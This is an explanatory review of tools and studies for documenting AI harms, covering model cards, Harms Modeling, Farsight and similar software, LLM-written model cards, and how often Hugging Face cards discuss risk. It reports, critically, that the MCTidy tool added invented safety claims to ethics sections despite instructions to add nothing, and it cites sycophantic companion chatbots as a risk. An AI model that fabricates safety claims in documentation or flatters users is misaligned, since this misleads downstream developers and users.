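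The effects on society don't appear in any single conversation. A city might close its free law clinics because the chatbot exists, or hopeless appeals might overload the courts. Ratings of individual cases miss this kind of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, rates reported incidents on 13 kinds of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, but does not capture harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

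A developer mainly sees the capability level. She can run the model thousands of times in an afternoon, but she never meets the tenant. If another company operates the chatbot, it may not share the conversations with her. Even the conversations end too early to show the harm, because a tenant who loses her appeal has no reason to come back and report it. According to *Framing Risk* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, a company deploying someone else's model may not realise that its own use brings different risks.

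The risks that developers document fit this account. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks that developers list on model cards with incidents in a public database. Developers concentrated on technical problems such as bias and model limitations, and paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which depend on how people behave. Still, the kinds of risk they concentrated on accounted for over half of the harms in the database, so the capability level is a reasonable place to start.

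### What the standards ask for

Under the heading "Map", NIST's AI Risk Management Framework recommends that an organisation document the system's purpose, its users and what they expect, the setting where it will be used, and its possible good and bad effects on individuals, communities and society. The organisation should then record how likely and how large each effect is. The evidence can include past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and comments from people outside the team. NIST also suggests that a team independent of the designers assess the effects.

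NIST accepts a scale as simple as red, amber and green if the organisation applies it the same way to all its AI systems. This would settle the dispute over "low" and "high" if both teams worked for the same company, but not if they worked for competitors. Organisations also set their own limit on acceptable risk. If the risks are too difficult to map, NIST suggests that they consider not deploying the system.

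Under a July 2025 White House plan, NIST was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). A false legal deadline would count as misinformation. In December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft successor for public comment, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, in which SI stands for "super intelligence".

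The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published more detailed guidance in *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42005. It covers how an organisation sets its impact scales and its thresholds for sensitive uses, and includes a template in an annex. The written assessment should cover intended and unintended uses, the places and languages of deployment, the people affected, system failures, foreseeable misuse, and measures to address the harms.

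NIST and ISO/IEC both want assessors to record benefits as well as harms, but a Risk Card has no field for benefits. To follow their guidance, an assessor of the legal chatbot would have to list the 200 harmful errors a month alongside the tenants who got correct advice and could not have afforded a lawyer.

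## What happened when developers filled in the forms

A format for describing harms is useful only if teams can fill it in, and researchers have rarely tested this under controlled conditions. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how people in industry handle AI ethics. Interviews were the most common method, used in 106 studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. The review found that companies now use toolkits and documentation more widely, but that these still fit poorly with particular products and working routines.

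The most direct evidence on language models comes from Brazil, where Silva and colleagues went through the questionnaires with developers of Portuguese language models and then asked them what they thought of each questionnaire. As far as the researchers know, nobody had evaluated AI ethics tools on language models before.

### From 213 tools to two

The search covered January 2019 to July 2023. Silva and colleagues kept tools that covered at least three ethical principles and whose questions developers could answer in an interview about a finished model. This excluded Datasheets for Datasets, which applies at an earlier stage, and software that tests only for fairness or only for privacy. Each tool takes hours to apply, so they narrowed the eight remaining tools to four that differed in length and style of question.

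Developers in the pilot wanted similar tools for earlier stages of development, because it is often not feasible to change a finished model and keep the same results.

The three main developers of CAPIVARA took part in the pilot. CAPIVARA adapts CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to Portuguese. On average, the developers gave Harms Modeling 4.67 out of 5, Model Cards 4.33, FactSheets 3.67 and ALTAI 2. ALTAI's questions contained terms they did not know, and its glossary did not always help. Length seems to have bothered them less, since Harms Modeling got the highest rating but took the longest, at about four hours. ALTAI took three hours, and Model Cards and FactSheets took two each.

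Silva and colleagues therefore dropped ALTAI and FactSheets from the main study. Three ratings are weak evidence for that decision, and the raters worked in the same research group as the interviewers. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces a high bias. All seven researchers were also among the twelve people who wrote the 2023 paper that introduced CAPIVARA.

The order of the tools may have mattered too. It was random, but a single team can only follow one order, and Harms Modeling came last. By then the developers had spent about seven hours discussing the ethics of their model. They said they would probably have raised more issues with the other tools if Harms Modeling had come first.

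Two of the three developers said that no tool had led them to discuss several malicious uses, such as fraud and writing code for cyberattacks. This gap may be due to the model rather than the questionnaires, because CAPIVARA matches images with captions and cannot write code.

For the main study, Silva and colleagues found 21 Portuguese models, picked four at random and invited their developers by email. Eleven people took part, in teams of two, two, three and four. An interviewer read out each question, and the whole team discussed it and agreed on an answer. The order of the two tools alternated between teams.

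The researchers then wrote the documents from the recordings. Each developer received the documents and had 15 days to complete a questionnaire alone. One never completed it, so the results cover ten people. The study took 35 sessions, each about an hour long, and each team was involved for two to three months.

### Thoroughness and readability

The developers thought that Harms Modeling found more and that Model Cards communicated better.

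| What the ten developers were comparing | Model Cards | Harms Modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 5 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| Tool that helped most to identify ethical considerations | 40% | 60% |
| Document that revealed more ethical considerations | 20% | 80% |
| Document that stakeholders would find more informative and understand better | 90% | 10% |
| Tool they would prefer to use again | 80% | 20% |

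One developer called Harms Modeling more complete but found that it assessed the technology in general instead of the model. Another had to "struggle" to find anything that fitted some of its questions, and said the Model Card was much closer to what they would have written without any tool. That developer meant this as praise, but it also suggests that the Model Card did little to change what they disclosed.

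When asked which documents they would like to share publicly with stakeholders, the developers chose only the Model Cards. Most of them would therefore have withheld the document they thought revealed more. A downstream developer deciding whether to build on one of these models would get only the easier-to-read version and would not know that a fuller one exists.

The gap in the average ratings is weaker evidence than it looks. Five of the ten developers gave both tools the same score, four preferred Model Cards and one preferred Harms Modeling. Without one developer who gave Model Cards a 4 and Harms Modeling a 1, the averages would be 4.1 and 3.9. The finding that 90% expected stakeholders to understand the Model Card better is much clearer, though it only measures what developers believe.

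The developers' opinions of the tools seem contradictory. Everyone who took a side agreed that each tool was useful for identifying a language model's risks, but most also agreed that identifying ethical considerations with it was complicated. On this question, seven of the eight who took a side agreed for Model Cards, and nine of ten for Harms Modeling. The published percentages leave out neutral answers, so the "100%" who found Model Cards useful for identifying risks works out to seven people, with three neutral.

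Inexperience could explain the difficulty. None of the ten developers had assessed the ethics of their model before the study. Four had heard of Model Cards, but none had used them. In the pilot, where two of the three developers had already done some ethical assessment, nobody found Model Cards complicated.

Three developers said they would use their preferred tool again, five said maybe and two said no. A researcher had already explained the tool, read out the questions and written up the results for them, so a team doing all this itself would probably be less keen to use it.

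### Disagreement after joint discussion

The final questionnaire listed 24 risks, three of them specific to Portuguese. Each developer had to say which of them the team's model had. Teammates had taken part in the same interviews and agreed on answers together, but their individual answers often differed.

| Team | Developers who answered | Risks all said yes to | Risks all said no to | Risks that split the team | Average disagreement between two members |
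|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 10 | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 3 | 14 | 2 | 8 | 22% |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 18 | 50% |

Three people have more chances to disagree than two, so the last column gives the share of risks on which two randomly chosen team members would differ. The two tables that Silva and colleagues published for Team 2 conflict on one risk, "increasing inequality". Both developers are marked "no" in one table and "yes" in the other, so the number of disagreements is the same whichever table is used.

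Team 4's answers do not look random, although pairs of its members disagreed half the time, as they would if they had answered by coin flip. In 17 of the team's 18 splits, two developers thought the model had the risk and one did not. The same person may have said no every time, but the published percentages do not identify individuals.

Only two risks caused disagreement within all four teams: failing to represent the culture and society of Brazil, and failing to represent those of Portuguese speakers in general. Nobody has defined how much of a culture a model ought to represent, and this explains the disagreement better than lack of knowledge does, because the developers presumably knew more about these subjects than about most of the list. Three others caused no disagreement within any team: revealing or inferring sensitive information, spreading false information, and nudging users towards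 unethical or illegal acts.

The two developers in Team 2 agreed that their model had almost none of the risks, including toxic language and false information. They may have been right, or they may have been complacent. The candidate models included some built for narrow fields, such as PetroBERT for the oil industry, and a model that only sorts technical reports is unlikely to produce toxic language. Outsiders can't check the developers' assessment because the researchers kept the names of the four models confidential.

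The wording of the question may have caused some of the splits. Suppose a team must say whether its legal advice chatbot "has" the risk of social stereotypes. One developer says yes because any model trained on text from the web could produce a stereotype. Her colleague says no because they filtered the data and he has never seen the chatbot produce one. They agree about the facts and disagree only about how likely a harm must be before it counts as a risk. Some splits may also have occurred because some people go along with the group in a meeting but give their real opinion when they answer alone.

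Silva and colleagues conclude that everyone involved in creating a model should help identify and document its ethical problems. However, all the developers in a team attended the interviews and still did not agree. It might help more to collect individual answers before the discussion and record any disagreement that remains. Readers learn more from being told that two of three developers expect a model to produce stereotypes than from seeing only "yes".

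### What the developers' ratings leave out

The ratings record developers' impressions of the tools. They cannot show how many harms the tools helped uncover, because nobody asked the developers to list their model's risks before the first interview, and no comparison team spent six hours discussing ethics without the tools. The final questionnaire could also have introduced developers to risks they had never considered, since it listed 24 risks, including the effect of language models on creative work, and asked which tool had addressed each one best.

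Many of the developers wanted Silva and colleagues to tell them how harmful their model was. The researchers did not, citing the scope of the study and their own backgrounds in computer science. The study therefore has no independent judgement of which risks were real. For example, nobody tested the model when one developer said that it leaks private information and another said it does not.

The eleven participants volunteered several hours for a study of ethics. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI) raises the possibility that tools for suggesting harms work better for developers who are already motivated to do this kind of work. If the same is true of questionnaires, a typical team would benefit less from them than these participants did.

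The comparison between the two documents is also limited because the researchers had to invent the layout of the Harms Modeling document. One participant could not see how anyone would turn the answers into a document. Nine of ten developers expected stakeholders to understand the Model Card better, but they were partly judging the researchers' layout. A clearer write-up of the same Harms Modeling answers might have done much better.

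The stakeholders never saw either document, as Silva and colleagues had decided not to publish them. The 90% is therefore a forecast by the developers, who already knew the models well and are poorly placed to notice what a stranger would find confusing. Silva and colleagues suggest that future research test such documents on other people.

The interviews ended in July 2024 and covered models that were available early that year. All four models were for Portuguese in a Brazilian context. Silva and colleagues do not claim that the results extend to other languages or to multilingual models, and they urge caution in reading the scores as a ranking of the tools.

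For each harm particular to Portuguese, seven of the ten developers credited a tool with addressing it, so the abstract's main negative conclusion, that the tools missed these harms, should also be treated with caution. The other three developers answered "none". Three developers also answered "none" for three of the general risks, including the danger that people rely too much on a chatbot that seems human. By this measure, the tools did about as well on the Portuguese risks as on the general risks they handled worst.

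*Avaliação de Ferramentas de Ética no Levantamento de Considerações Éticas*, an earlier summary in Portuguese by Silva, Ferreira and colleagues, had already drawn the negative conclusion from the interviews with the four teams alone, so its appearance in the abstract was not a slip. It probably reflects the researchers' own view of the questionnaires, neither of which has a question about Brazilian culture. The developers may have reached the subject anyway while answering a broader question, and then credited the tool.

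The Portuguese summary also concludes that the tools require prior knowledge of AI ethics. The results of the pilot and the main study fit this conclusion, since the more experienced developers had less trouble. But those developers had also used twice as many tools, and they worked alongside the interviewers. Any of these three differences could have made Model Cards seem easy to them.

### What developers say and what they write

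The researchers wrote the documents from recordings, so they could include a harm that a developer mentioned once in conversation. Developers who fill in a form themselves have to decide what to write down. Nunes and colleagues at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) studied that decision in their think-aloud sessions with eight people.

Nunes first reported the sessions in a 2021 master's dissertation, *Evaluating approaches for developers’ ethical reasoning and communication about Machine Learning models*, so they took place by 2021, before the 2024 journal article. Participants read a summary of four principles from medical ethics before designing their imaginary loan or admissions systems: autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. The sessions lasted 82 minutes on average, including a final interview.

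Two researchers then marked every passage of ethical reflection and found 111 in the transcripts and 31 on the cards. Some kinds of reflection made it onto the cards much more often than others.

| Subject of the passage | Spoken | Written |
|---|---|---|
| The designer's own values | 8 | 6 |
| How much the system should decide by itself | 13 | 7 |
| Whether a development choice is ethical | 22 | 4 |
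| Consequences the designer wants to avoid | 14 | 2 |
| People the system could affect | 9 | 0 |

The article gives the last figure as zero in most places, but mentions a single written passage in its discussion.

Developers often wrote on the card that a person should check the system's decisions, but they mostly left out the reasons. A bank employee who reads such a card would learn that she should review each loan decision, but not what kind of mistake to look for. For example, one participant designing the admissions system reasoned that applicants from poorer families might have lower grades because they had to work while studying. A reviewer would need to know this, but the card did not mention it.

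The raw totals exaggerate the loss. People who think aloud repeat themselves and try out ideas they later drop, so speech will always contain more passages. Twelve of the spoken passages came from the interview afterwards, when the researchers asked directly about people the system might affect. The share of distinct concerns that reached the card would be a fairer measure, but Nunes and colleagues do not report it.

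Participants wrote about choices they considered ethical, but never about choices they considered unethical. One said aloud that he could be "a little unethical" and ask loan applicants for their address. He later wrote in the card that the model might draw false conclusions about income from an address, but he did not present this as an ethical problem.

Because the participants said they had left out nothing relevant, Nunes and colleagues infer that the omissions were a conscious choice. The evidence is also consistent with mistakes. The participant who left age on her card after calling it unfair said she had removed it, so she seems to have forgotten to.

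Other omissions may have seemed reasonable, since a designer who has decided against using race in a model may see no point in mentioning it. Nunes and colleagues argue that the next developer, who sees only the card, may make the choice that the original team rejected. A field for rejected options would address this more directly than another general question about ethics.

The participants mostly said "I" when speaking, but on the cards they wrote impersonally, for example recommending a manual review without telling the reader who should do it. Nunes and colleagues suggest that this can hide the developers' responsibility. It may also be ordinary technical style, since few engineers write "I" in a specification.

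The participants were all graduate students in one department. The two researchers who analysed the transcripts knew the participants, some of whom had been their classmates or collaborators. The summary of ethical principles could have prompted much of the reflection, so the study cannot show how much the Model Card contributed. Each participant also used a second documentation tool in a separate session, but the article leaves the comparison between the two tools for later work.

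Still, the students had little to lose by being frank, because their systems were imaginary. Developers at a company would probably leave out more, since they would have to consider lawyers, managers and customers before putting an unethical option in writing.

### Outside ratings of the harms that teams find

In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) asked outsiders to rate the quality of the harms that participants identified. Neither Brazilian study measured this. In ten workshops, 54 people listed benefits, risks and remedies for either a companion chatbot for emotional support or a medical system for allocating donor kidneys. Half the teams could use an AI assistant.

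Most teams followed one of two structured methods. In the Futures Wheel, a team writes the product in the middle of a page, asks what would happen if it became common, and then asks what would follow from each answer. In Empathy Mapping, the team picks someone with an interest in the product and writes down what that person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. Two of the chatbot teams had only a blank canvas.

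Govers and colleagues told the teams to describe each risk precisely enough for another developer to act on it. For instance, "mental health" was too vague, but a sycophantic relationship with the companion was specific enough. Five raters then scored every risk on plausibility, probability, severity and other criteria.

For the chatbot, the structured methods did clearly better than the blank canvas, which suggests that good prompts help beyond what free discussion achieves. The AI assistant also helped. Teams that had it listed 96 risks, compared with 80 for teams without it, and their average plausibility score was 3.86 out of 5, compared with 3.56. For the kidney system, teams with the assistant listed 46 risks and the others listed 42. The assistant made no significant difference to how plausible or severe these risks were, but it did make them somewhat more specific to the product.

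The risks the human participants identified were more often about long-term effects and whole social systems, while the assistant's were mainly about what the model could or could not do. Some teams consulted the assistant only when they ran out of ideas or time, and one participant noticed that the group became less critical of its suggestions under time pressure.

These results are less reliable than the number of participants suggests. The ten workshops covered ten combinations of product, method and AI help, so each combination had only one team. One talkative or well-informed group could explain a difference that looks like an effect of the method. The participants, who included researchers, students and private-sector workers, were also not existing teams. They had to imagine that they were developers at the company, so they could not draw on knowledge of a real model and had no product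 of their own to defend.

The raters came from an online panel and worked in law or AI engineering, which does not qualify them to judge a kidney allocation system. They also scored only the risks a team had listed, so a team could score well for plausible, severe and specific risks while missing the one most likely to kill a patient.

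## Software that suggests harms to developers

A questionnaire has the same questions for every product. Researchers have also built programs that suggest harms for a specific product, usually by having a language model generate them. Govers and colleagues used an AI assistant of this kind in their workshops. Other programs write the whole model card.

### Farsight

Farsight is for people who build applications by writing prompts, which are instructions to a language model in ordinary language. Many of these people are not programmers. Before designing it, Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024, *FARSIGHT*) interviewed ten such people at Google. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while writing prompts. Farsight therefore runs inside the program where people write and test their prompts, so they don't have to open a separate checklist.

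Wang and colleagues illustrate it with an imagined English teacher in Vietnam who is writing a prompt for an application that comments on her students' essays.

1. When she runs the prompt, Farsight converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It compares this with the embeddings of more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. A warning symbol shows how many reports are similar.
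2. She clicks the symbol and a sidebar opens with the headlines of up to 30 similar reports. Below them are possible uses of her application, each with one harm, which a language model has generated and sorted into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuse. One harm is that students may feel they are not getting personal feedback.
3. She opens a larger window, where the language model summarises her prompt and she corrects the summary. Clicking on the summary produces a set of uses, clicking on a use produces the people it affects, and clicking on a person produces harms. The result is a tree with four levels.
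4. She edits the tree. She deletes the suggestion that teachers will lose their jobs, which she thinks is irrelevant. Next to "teacher" is an empty box with the question "increased labor?", and she realises that checking the application's comments could take longer than marking the essays herself. She adds that harm and exports the tree as a text file.

The warning symbol is a crude measure of risk because it depends on how many news reports resemble the prompt. It may miss dangerous applications of a new kind and give strong warnings about harmless ones in fields that are often in the news.

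### Harms found before and after using Farsight

Wang and colleagues tested the tool on 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Participants first had ten minutes to list the harms that an email summariser could cause, without help. They then had up to 25 minutes to list the harms of a program that detects toxic text, with one of three aids. Finally, they had ten minutes to list the harms of an article summariser, again without help.

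Fourteen people used Farsight, and 14 used Farsight Lite, which has the symbol and the sidebar but no tree. The other 14 used a written guide that combined Microsoft's Harms Modeling with a taxonomy of 20 kinds of harm. Between the first task and the last, the average number of harms that people found on their own rose by 2.42 in the Farsight group and by 3.00 in the Farsight Lite group, but fell by 0.14 in the group that used the written guide.

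This is good evidence that the suggestions helped participants think of harms on their own, since they came up with the additional harms in the last task without the software. The group with the written guide did the same tasks in the same order and did not improve, which makes it less likely that the article summariser was simply an easier subject.

However, the comparison with the guide is weaker than it looks. Wang and colleagues tested whether each group had improved, but not whether the Farsight groups had improved more than the guide group. Three of the 14 people in the guide group found fewer harms after using it, perhaps because it had tired them, which has a large effect on such a small group's average. The last task also came straight after the second, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement would last until the participants' next project.

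The paper's discussion section describes the full version as more effective than Farsight Lite on all measures, but Farsight Lite did better on the number of harms participants found on their own. The groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance. The tree may have changed the kinds of harm people thought of more than the number. After using the full version, more participants considered people affected indirectly and harms that follow from other harms.

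Seven raters scored the likelihood and severity of the 989 harms from all the tasks, with three raters for each harm. Four of the raters had co-written the paper, but none of them knew which aid a participant had used. The average scores did not change significantly after participants used any of the three aids, but the scores are hard to interpret because the raters barely agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For example, one participant wrote that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and the three raters scored its likelihood 1, 3 and 4 out of 4. The study shows that people listed more harms, but it could easily have missed a change in the quality of those harms.

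In a further task, 28 of the participants used a different aid than before to list harms for a maths tutor. People listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide. This result is weaker evidence of their own thinking, because the lists could include harms that the language model had written and the participant had only selected.

In the recordings, most participants at first started from ways the model could fail, such as a wrong summary. After seeing suggestions, more of them started from a use and the people involved in it. When Farsight suggested that personnel departments might use the toxicity detector to screen job applicants, one participant reasoned that it would probably reject more people from under-represented groups and so damage the company's diversity hiring. Another noted that both online moderators and hate groups might use the detector, and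 that moderators could get death threats from groups whose posts they removed.

Participants disagreed about Farsight's other suggestions, such as that scammers could use the maths tutor to explain investment schemes to their victims. Some found this interesting and others found it unrealistic. Several people also disliked getting a long list of harms with no remedies, and one said it made them anxious.

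### Other programs that suggest harms

Wang and colleagues built on AHA! (short for "Anticipating Harms of AI"), a program that Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) designed for systems that make yes/no decisions. The user describes a product, such as a system that screens job applicants. The program makes a table with a row for each affected person or group and a column for each way the system could go wrong. Each cell contains an unfinished story. In one, the reader is a qualified applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and the story breaks off at "you may be harmed because". GPT-3, an early large language model, or a paid online worker completes each story.

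Buçinca and colleagues produced 4,113 examples of possible harms for five products and judged only 7% of them to be nonsense or not a harm. Examples in which a system failed to detect toxic language more often involved demeaning treatment of a group, while those in which it wrongly accused someone more often involved losing a job or an opportunity. Specifying that an error was severe or happened repeatedly made no significant difference.

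GPT-3 and the 98 workers found similar numbers of kinds of harm, but not all the same ones. GPT-3 gave more examples of poor service and lost opportunities, while the workers gave more examples of legal trouble, damaged reputations and demeaning portrayals. For a content moderation system, the workers covered an average of 13.9 kinds of harm per affected group, GPT-3 covered 12.9, and the two together covered 18.5. Part of that increase is because the combined set had about twice as many examples.

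The nine responsible AI professionals whom Buçinca and colleagues interviewed said that AHA! had shown them harms they doubted they would have found themselves. They also warned that it could replace the work of imagining harms with the demanding work of reviewing them. A small team might have to read hundreds of examples to find the five that apply to its product.

RiskRAG starts from a model and drafts its risks for the developer, using the cards of other models and incident reports. Its suggestions are limited by the quality of those cards, and developers often copy risk text from one card to another.

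Past incidents are useful only if they resemble the new product in relevant ways. Some Farsight users complained that the news reports had little to do with their prompt. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) tries to improve the match by comparing products and incidents on their wording and on eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use and the intended users. For a digital wallet, it retrieved an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. A search based on wording alone retrieved a dispute about the images used to train an image generator.

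The language model GPT-4o rated RiskLens's choice above the wording-only choice in 212 of 246 comparisons. But RiskLens had learned to rank incidents from 50,000 relevance scores that GPT-4o also supplied, so the result partly shows that RiskLens had learned to match GPT-4o's ratings. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them, which is reassuring, although the researcher was not an independent judge.

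Tang and colleagues also had 21 people draw up a plan for assessing a product's risks, use RiskLens, and revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 criteria, including completeness and rigour. The study had no comparison group, and people who spend another hour on a plan will probably think it has improved, regardless of which software they used.

### Value–Harm Cards

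In *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit*, Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026) kept AI out of the process because they worried that designers would hand it the most important judgements. Their toolkit has 24 Value–Harm Cards. Each card defines a value, such as trust, and gives an example and questions about how a design could support or damage it. Fourteen cards cover good experiences a product could enable, and ten cover protection from harmful ones. A separate library describes eight things AI can do, such as forecasting.

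In the first part of the study, 30 designers watched a walkthrough video about the cards and another about the library, then filled in a survey. On seven-point scales, they gave the cards average ratings of 6.57 for clarity, 5.87 for usefulness and 6.33 for comprehensiveness. They rated the usefulness of the whole toolkit at 6.47 and their likelihood of adopting it at 5.57.

These ratings show that experienced designers could follow the presentation and liked the idea. They cannot show that the cards help anyone find harms, because the designers had not used them and had no other tool to compare them with. A single question measured each quality, and the answers are not very precise. The whole toolkit scored higher for usefulness than either of its two parts (the library scored 5.70).

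The survey was more useful for finding faults. Twenty-six designers were reluctant to leave their usual design software for a separate website, and 21 questioned the sliders for scoring a product on each value. One asked how a 5 on trust differed from a 6. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues removed the sliders and moved the cards into a popular online whiteboard. Twelve designers then used the new version in a design exercise while thinking aloud. Interviews with them suggest that the cards encouraged reflection and helped them anticipate harms, but this study, too, did not compare them with designers working without the cards.

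### Programs that write the card

Developers can skip more of the work by having software write the documentation. Earlier programs filled in cards from structured records or data scientists' code notebooks. CardGen instead retrieves relevant passages from a model's existing documents and has a language model write the card from them.

In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) tested two programs on 48 popular models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. MCTidy rearranges an existing model card to fit Mitchell and colleagues' template, with two added sections. MCGenie writes a new card from the files that developers publish with a model, such as its settings and any research paper about it.

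To test MCGenie, the researchers removed each model's existing card and gave the remaining files to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model from Google. They told it to use only those files, cite a source for every piece of information, and write "Insufficient information" where the files had no answer.

They first measured how similar the new cards were in meaning to the originals. The average similarity was 0.9 out of 1, but some of the highest scores were for sections that had little or no content in either version. Scores were lower for caveats and recommendations, which need more interpretation and are more relevant to harm.

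Next, they checked the facts with a jury of language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared each section with the files it cited, and GPT-5 resolved disagreements. The jury found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards and one to three faulty sections in each of the others. In about 60% of the errors, the card misreported the cited file, for example by giving the wrong size for a dataset. Another 23% were plausible but unsupported guesses, such as inferring a model's language from its name. The rest were faulty citations, some caused by contradictions between the developers' own files.

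One member of the jury was the same model that had written the cards, and nobody checked by hand whether the flagged errors were real. The jury also checked only for false statements, so a card that omitted every harm could be rated fully correct.

The ethical considerations section was empty in 15 of the 48 generated cards, compared with 13 of the originals. The researchers also ran MCGenie without the research paper for the 26 models that had one, and the section was then empty in 18 cards. Better language models will probably make fewer factual errors, but they cannot include a team's view of a harm if the team never wrote it down.

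More worryingly, MCTidy put invented or misinterpreted content in the ethical considerations section of 15 of the 48 cards, although its instructions were to move text without adding anything. In ten cards, it copied the template's description of what belongs in the section. In the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat, a Chinese language model, it added general claims about safety practices that were absent from the original. Such errors appeared in 31% of the ethics sections, compared with 10% of all sections.

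Toma and colleagues consider these additions low-risk because they are vague and easy to correct. That is true if someone who knows the model reads the card before publication. A downstream developer has no original to compare the card with, and could take an invented sentence about safety as evidence that somebody tested the model.

### Wider thinking or unread text

Only two of these studies measured whether people found more or better harms with the help of software.

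| Study | Comparison | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Each person before and after one of three aids | Number of harms found, with ratings of likelihood and severity |
| Govers and colleagues | Teams with and without an AI assistant | Number of harms found, with ratings of quality |
| Buçinca and colleagues | GPT-3 and online workers | Harms in the program's output, and professionals' opinions of it |
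| Tang and colleagues | Plans before and after using RiskLens | Participants' ratings of their own plans |
| Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues | Two parts of one toolkit | Clarity, usefulness and other opinions |
| Toma and colleagues | Generated or rearranged cards and the originals | Accuracy and completeness of the text |

Suggestions can help because people overlook harms outside their own experience. One participant in the Farsight study admitted to having a very American point of view and had not considered that a government might use the product to monitor people's phones. A program can raise such a possibility in seconds, and the developer can delete it if it is irrelevant. After using Farsight, people were better at identifying harms without it, which suggests that at least some of them learned a way of thinking from it.

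The argument against this software is that a list of harms used to be a sign that somebody had thought about them, and software can now produce one without anyone doing so. Gebru and colleagues advised against automating datasheets for a similar reason. Participants in workshops run by Govers and colleagues had the same worry, and one said the assistant was "teaching them not to think". Yet fewer than a quarter of the ideas in the workshops came directly from the assistant, so these teams did not simply copy its output. However, they were volunteers in a study about harm, and a developer who has to complete a form before a launch has more reason to accept whatever the software suggests.

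A list of suggested harms can also draw developers' attention to some harms and away from others. In AHA!, GPT-3 produced fewer examples of demeaning portrayals than the online workers did, so a team that relied on GPT-3 alone might have given that harm too little thought. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment (2024)* examines the same problem by comparing the categories of harm that different language models generate.

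Suggestions may also affect how people feel about a product. In the workshops on the companion chatbot, people whose team had the assistant were less anxious afterwards than those without it (1.77 compared with 2.47 out of 5). They were also more comfortable using the chatbot or recommending it to a friend (2.74 compared with 1.97). The assistant proposed remedies as well as harms, which may explain why it reassured people while Farsight made some of its users anxious. The reassurance would be a problem if nobody implemented the remedies.

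Much of this disagreement is about when the software should make suggestions. In the early workshops, participants found automatic suggestions intrusive, so Govers and colleagues changed the assistant to give hints on request. Several people then preferred to come up with their own ideas first. The professionals who reviewed AHA! were divided over whether to use it at the start or as a second check. None of these studies compared the two orders, although a simple experiment could do so by having half the teams list harms before seeing any suggestions and the other half see the suggestions first.

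Until someone tests which order works better, it seems safer for a team to list possible harms before seeing the program's suggestions, because it can then compare the two lists. The team could also record which harms the software suggested and how team members checked each one. Unchecked entries could stay in the internal record, labeled as unchecked, until someone checks them.

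## What published model cards say about harm

Very few model cards on Hugging Face contain substantive information about risks. Rao and colleagues collected the 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects. They found such a section on 64,116 cards, or 14%, but about 85% of these sections had no real content. In 52,983 of them, the developer had left the site's default template unchanged, and others only referred readers to a related card.

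That leaves 9,668 cards with actual risk information, about 2% of all cards. Another 300,000 or so models had no card.

In *Responsible AI in the OSS* (open source software), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues found almost the same figure with a different method. They removed placeholder text from the cards of 456,545 models that were ready for use in June 2024, then counted what remained. Only 2.2% of the models had risk information, while 15.9% had information about how the developer had tested them. In a smaller sample of 7,092 models with known size and training data, 7.9% had risk information. Models for medicine or finance were no more likely to have it than other models.

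### The default template

Hugging Face's template has a section called "Bias, Risks, and Limitations". Until someone fills it in, it contains "More Information Needed" and a recommendation that users "should be made aware of the risks, biases and limitations of the model". The recommendation is part of the template and doesn't mention any specific risk, although it looks like advice from the developer. Some programs for training models create a card from the template automatically, so a card can have a risk section that nobody has edited.

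Untouched templates were much rarer in 2022. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) covers all 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022. Of these, 17.4% had a limitations section and 74.3% had a training section. Rao and colleagues searched the same cards with their own method and found a risk section on 17%, so the fall to 14% by 2024 looks small.

Only 367 of the sections from 2022 lacked risk information. The share of all cards with actual risk information therefore fell from about 13% in 2022 to 2% in 2024. (The paper gives two totals for the 2022 sections, and the larger one would make the 2022 share 16%.) The number of cards with such information more than doubled, but the total number of cards grew fourteenfold.

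The most popular models have fuller cards. In 2022, 39% of the 100 most-downloaded models with cards had a limitations section. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, which are general-purpose models whose trained parameters anyone can download. In January 2026, 498 of them had a card and 376 had fields specifically about safety.

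| Date | Study | What it covered | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards | Limitations section | 17.4% |
| June 2024 | Chakraborti and colleagues | 456,545 usable models | Risk text other than placeholders | 2.2% |
| July 2024 | Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards | Any risk section | 14% |
| July 2024 | Rao and colleagues | 461,181 cards | Risk section with content | 2% |
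| January 2026 | Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded open-weight models | Safety-specific fields | 75.2% |

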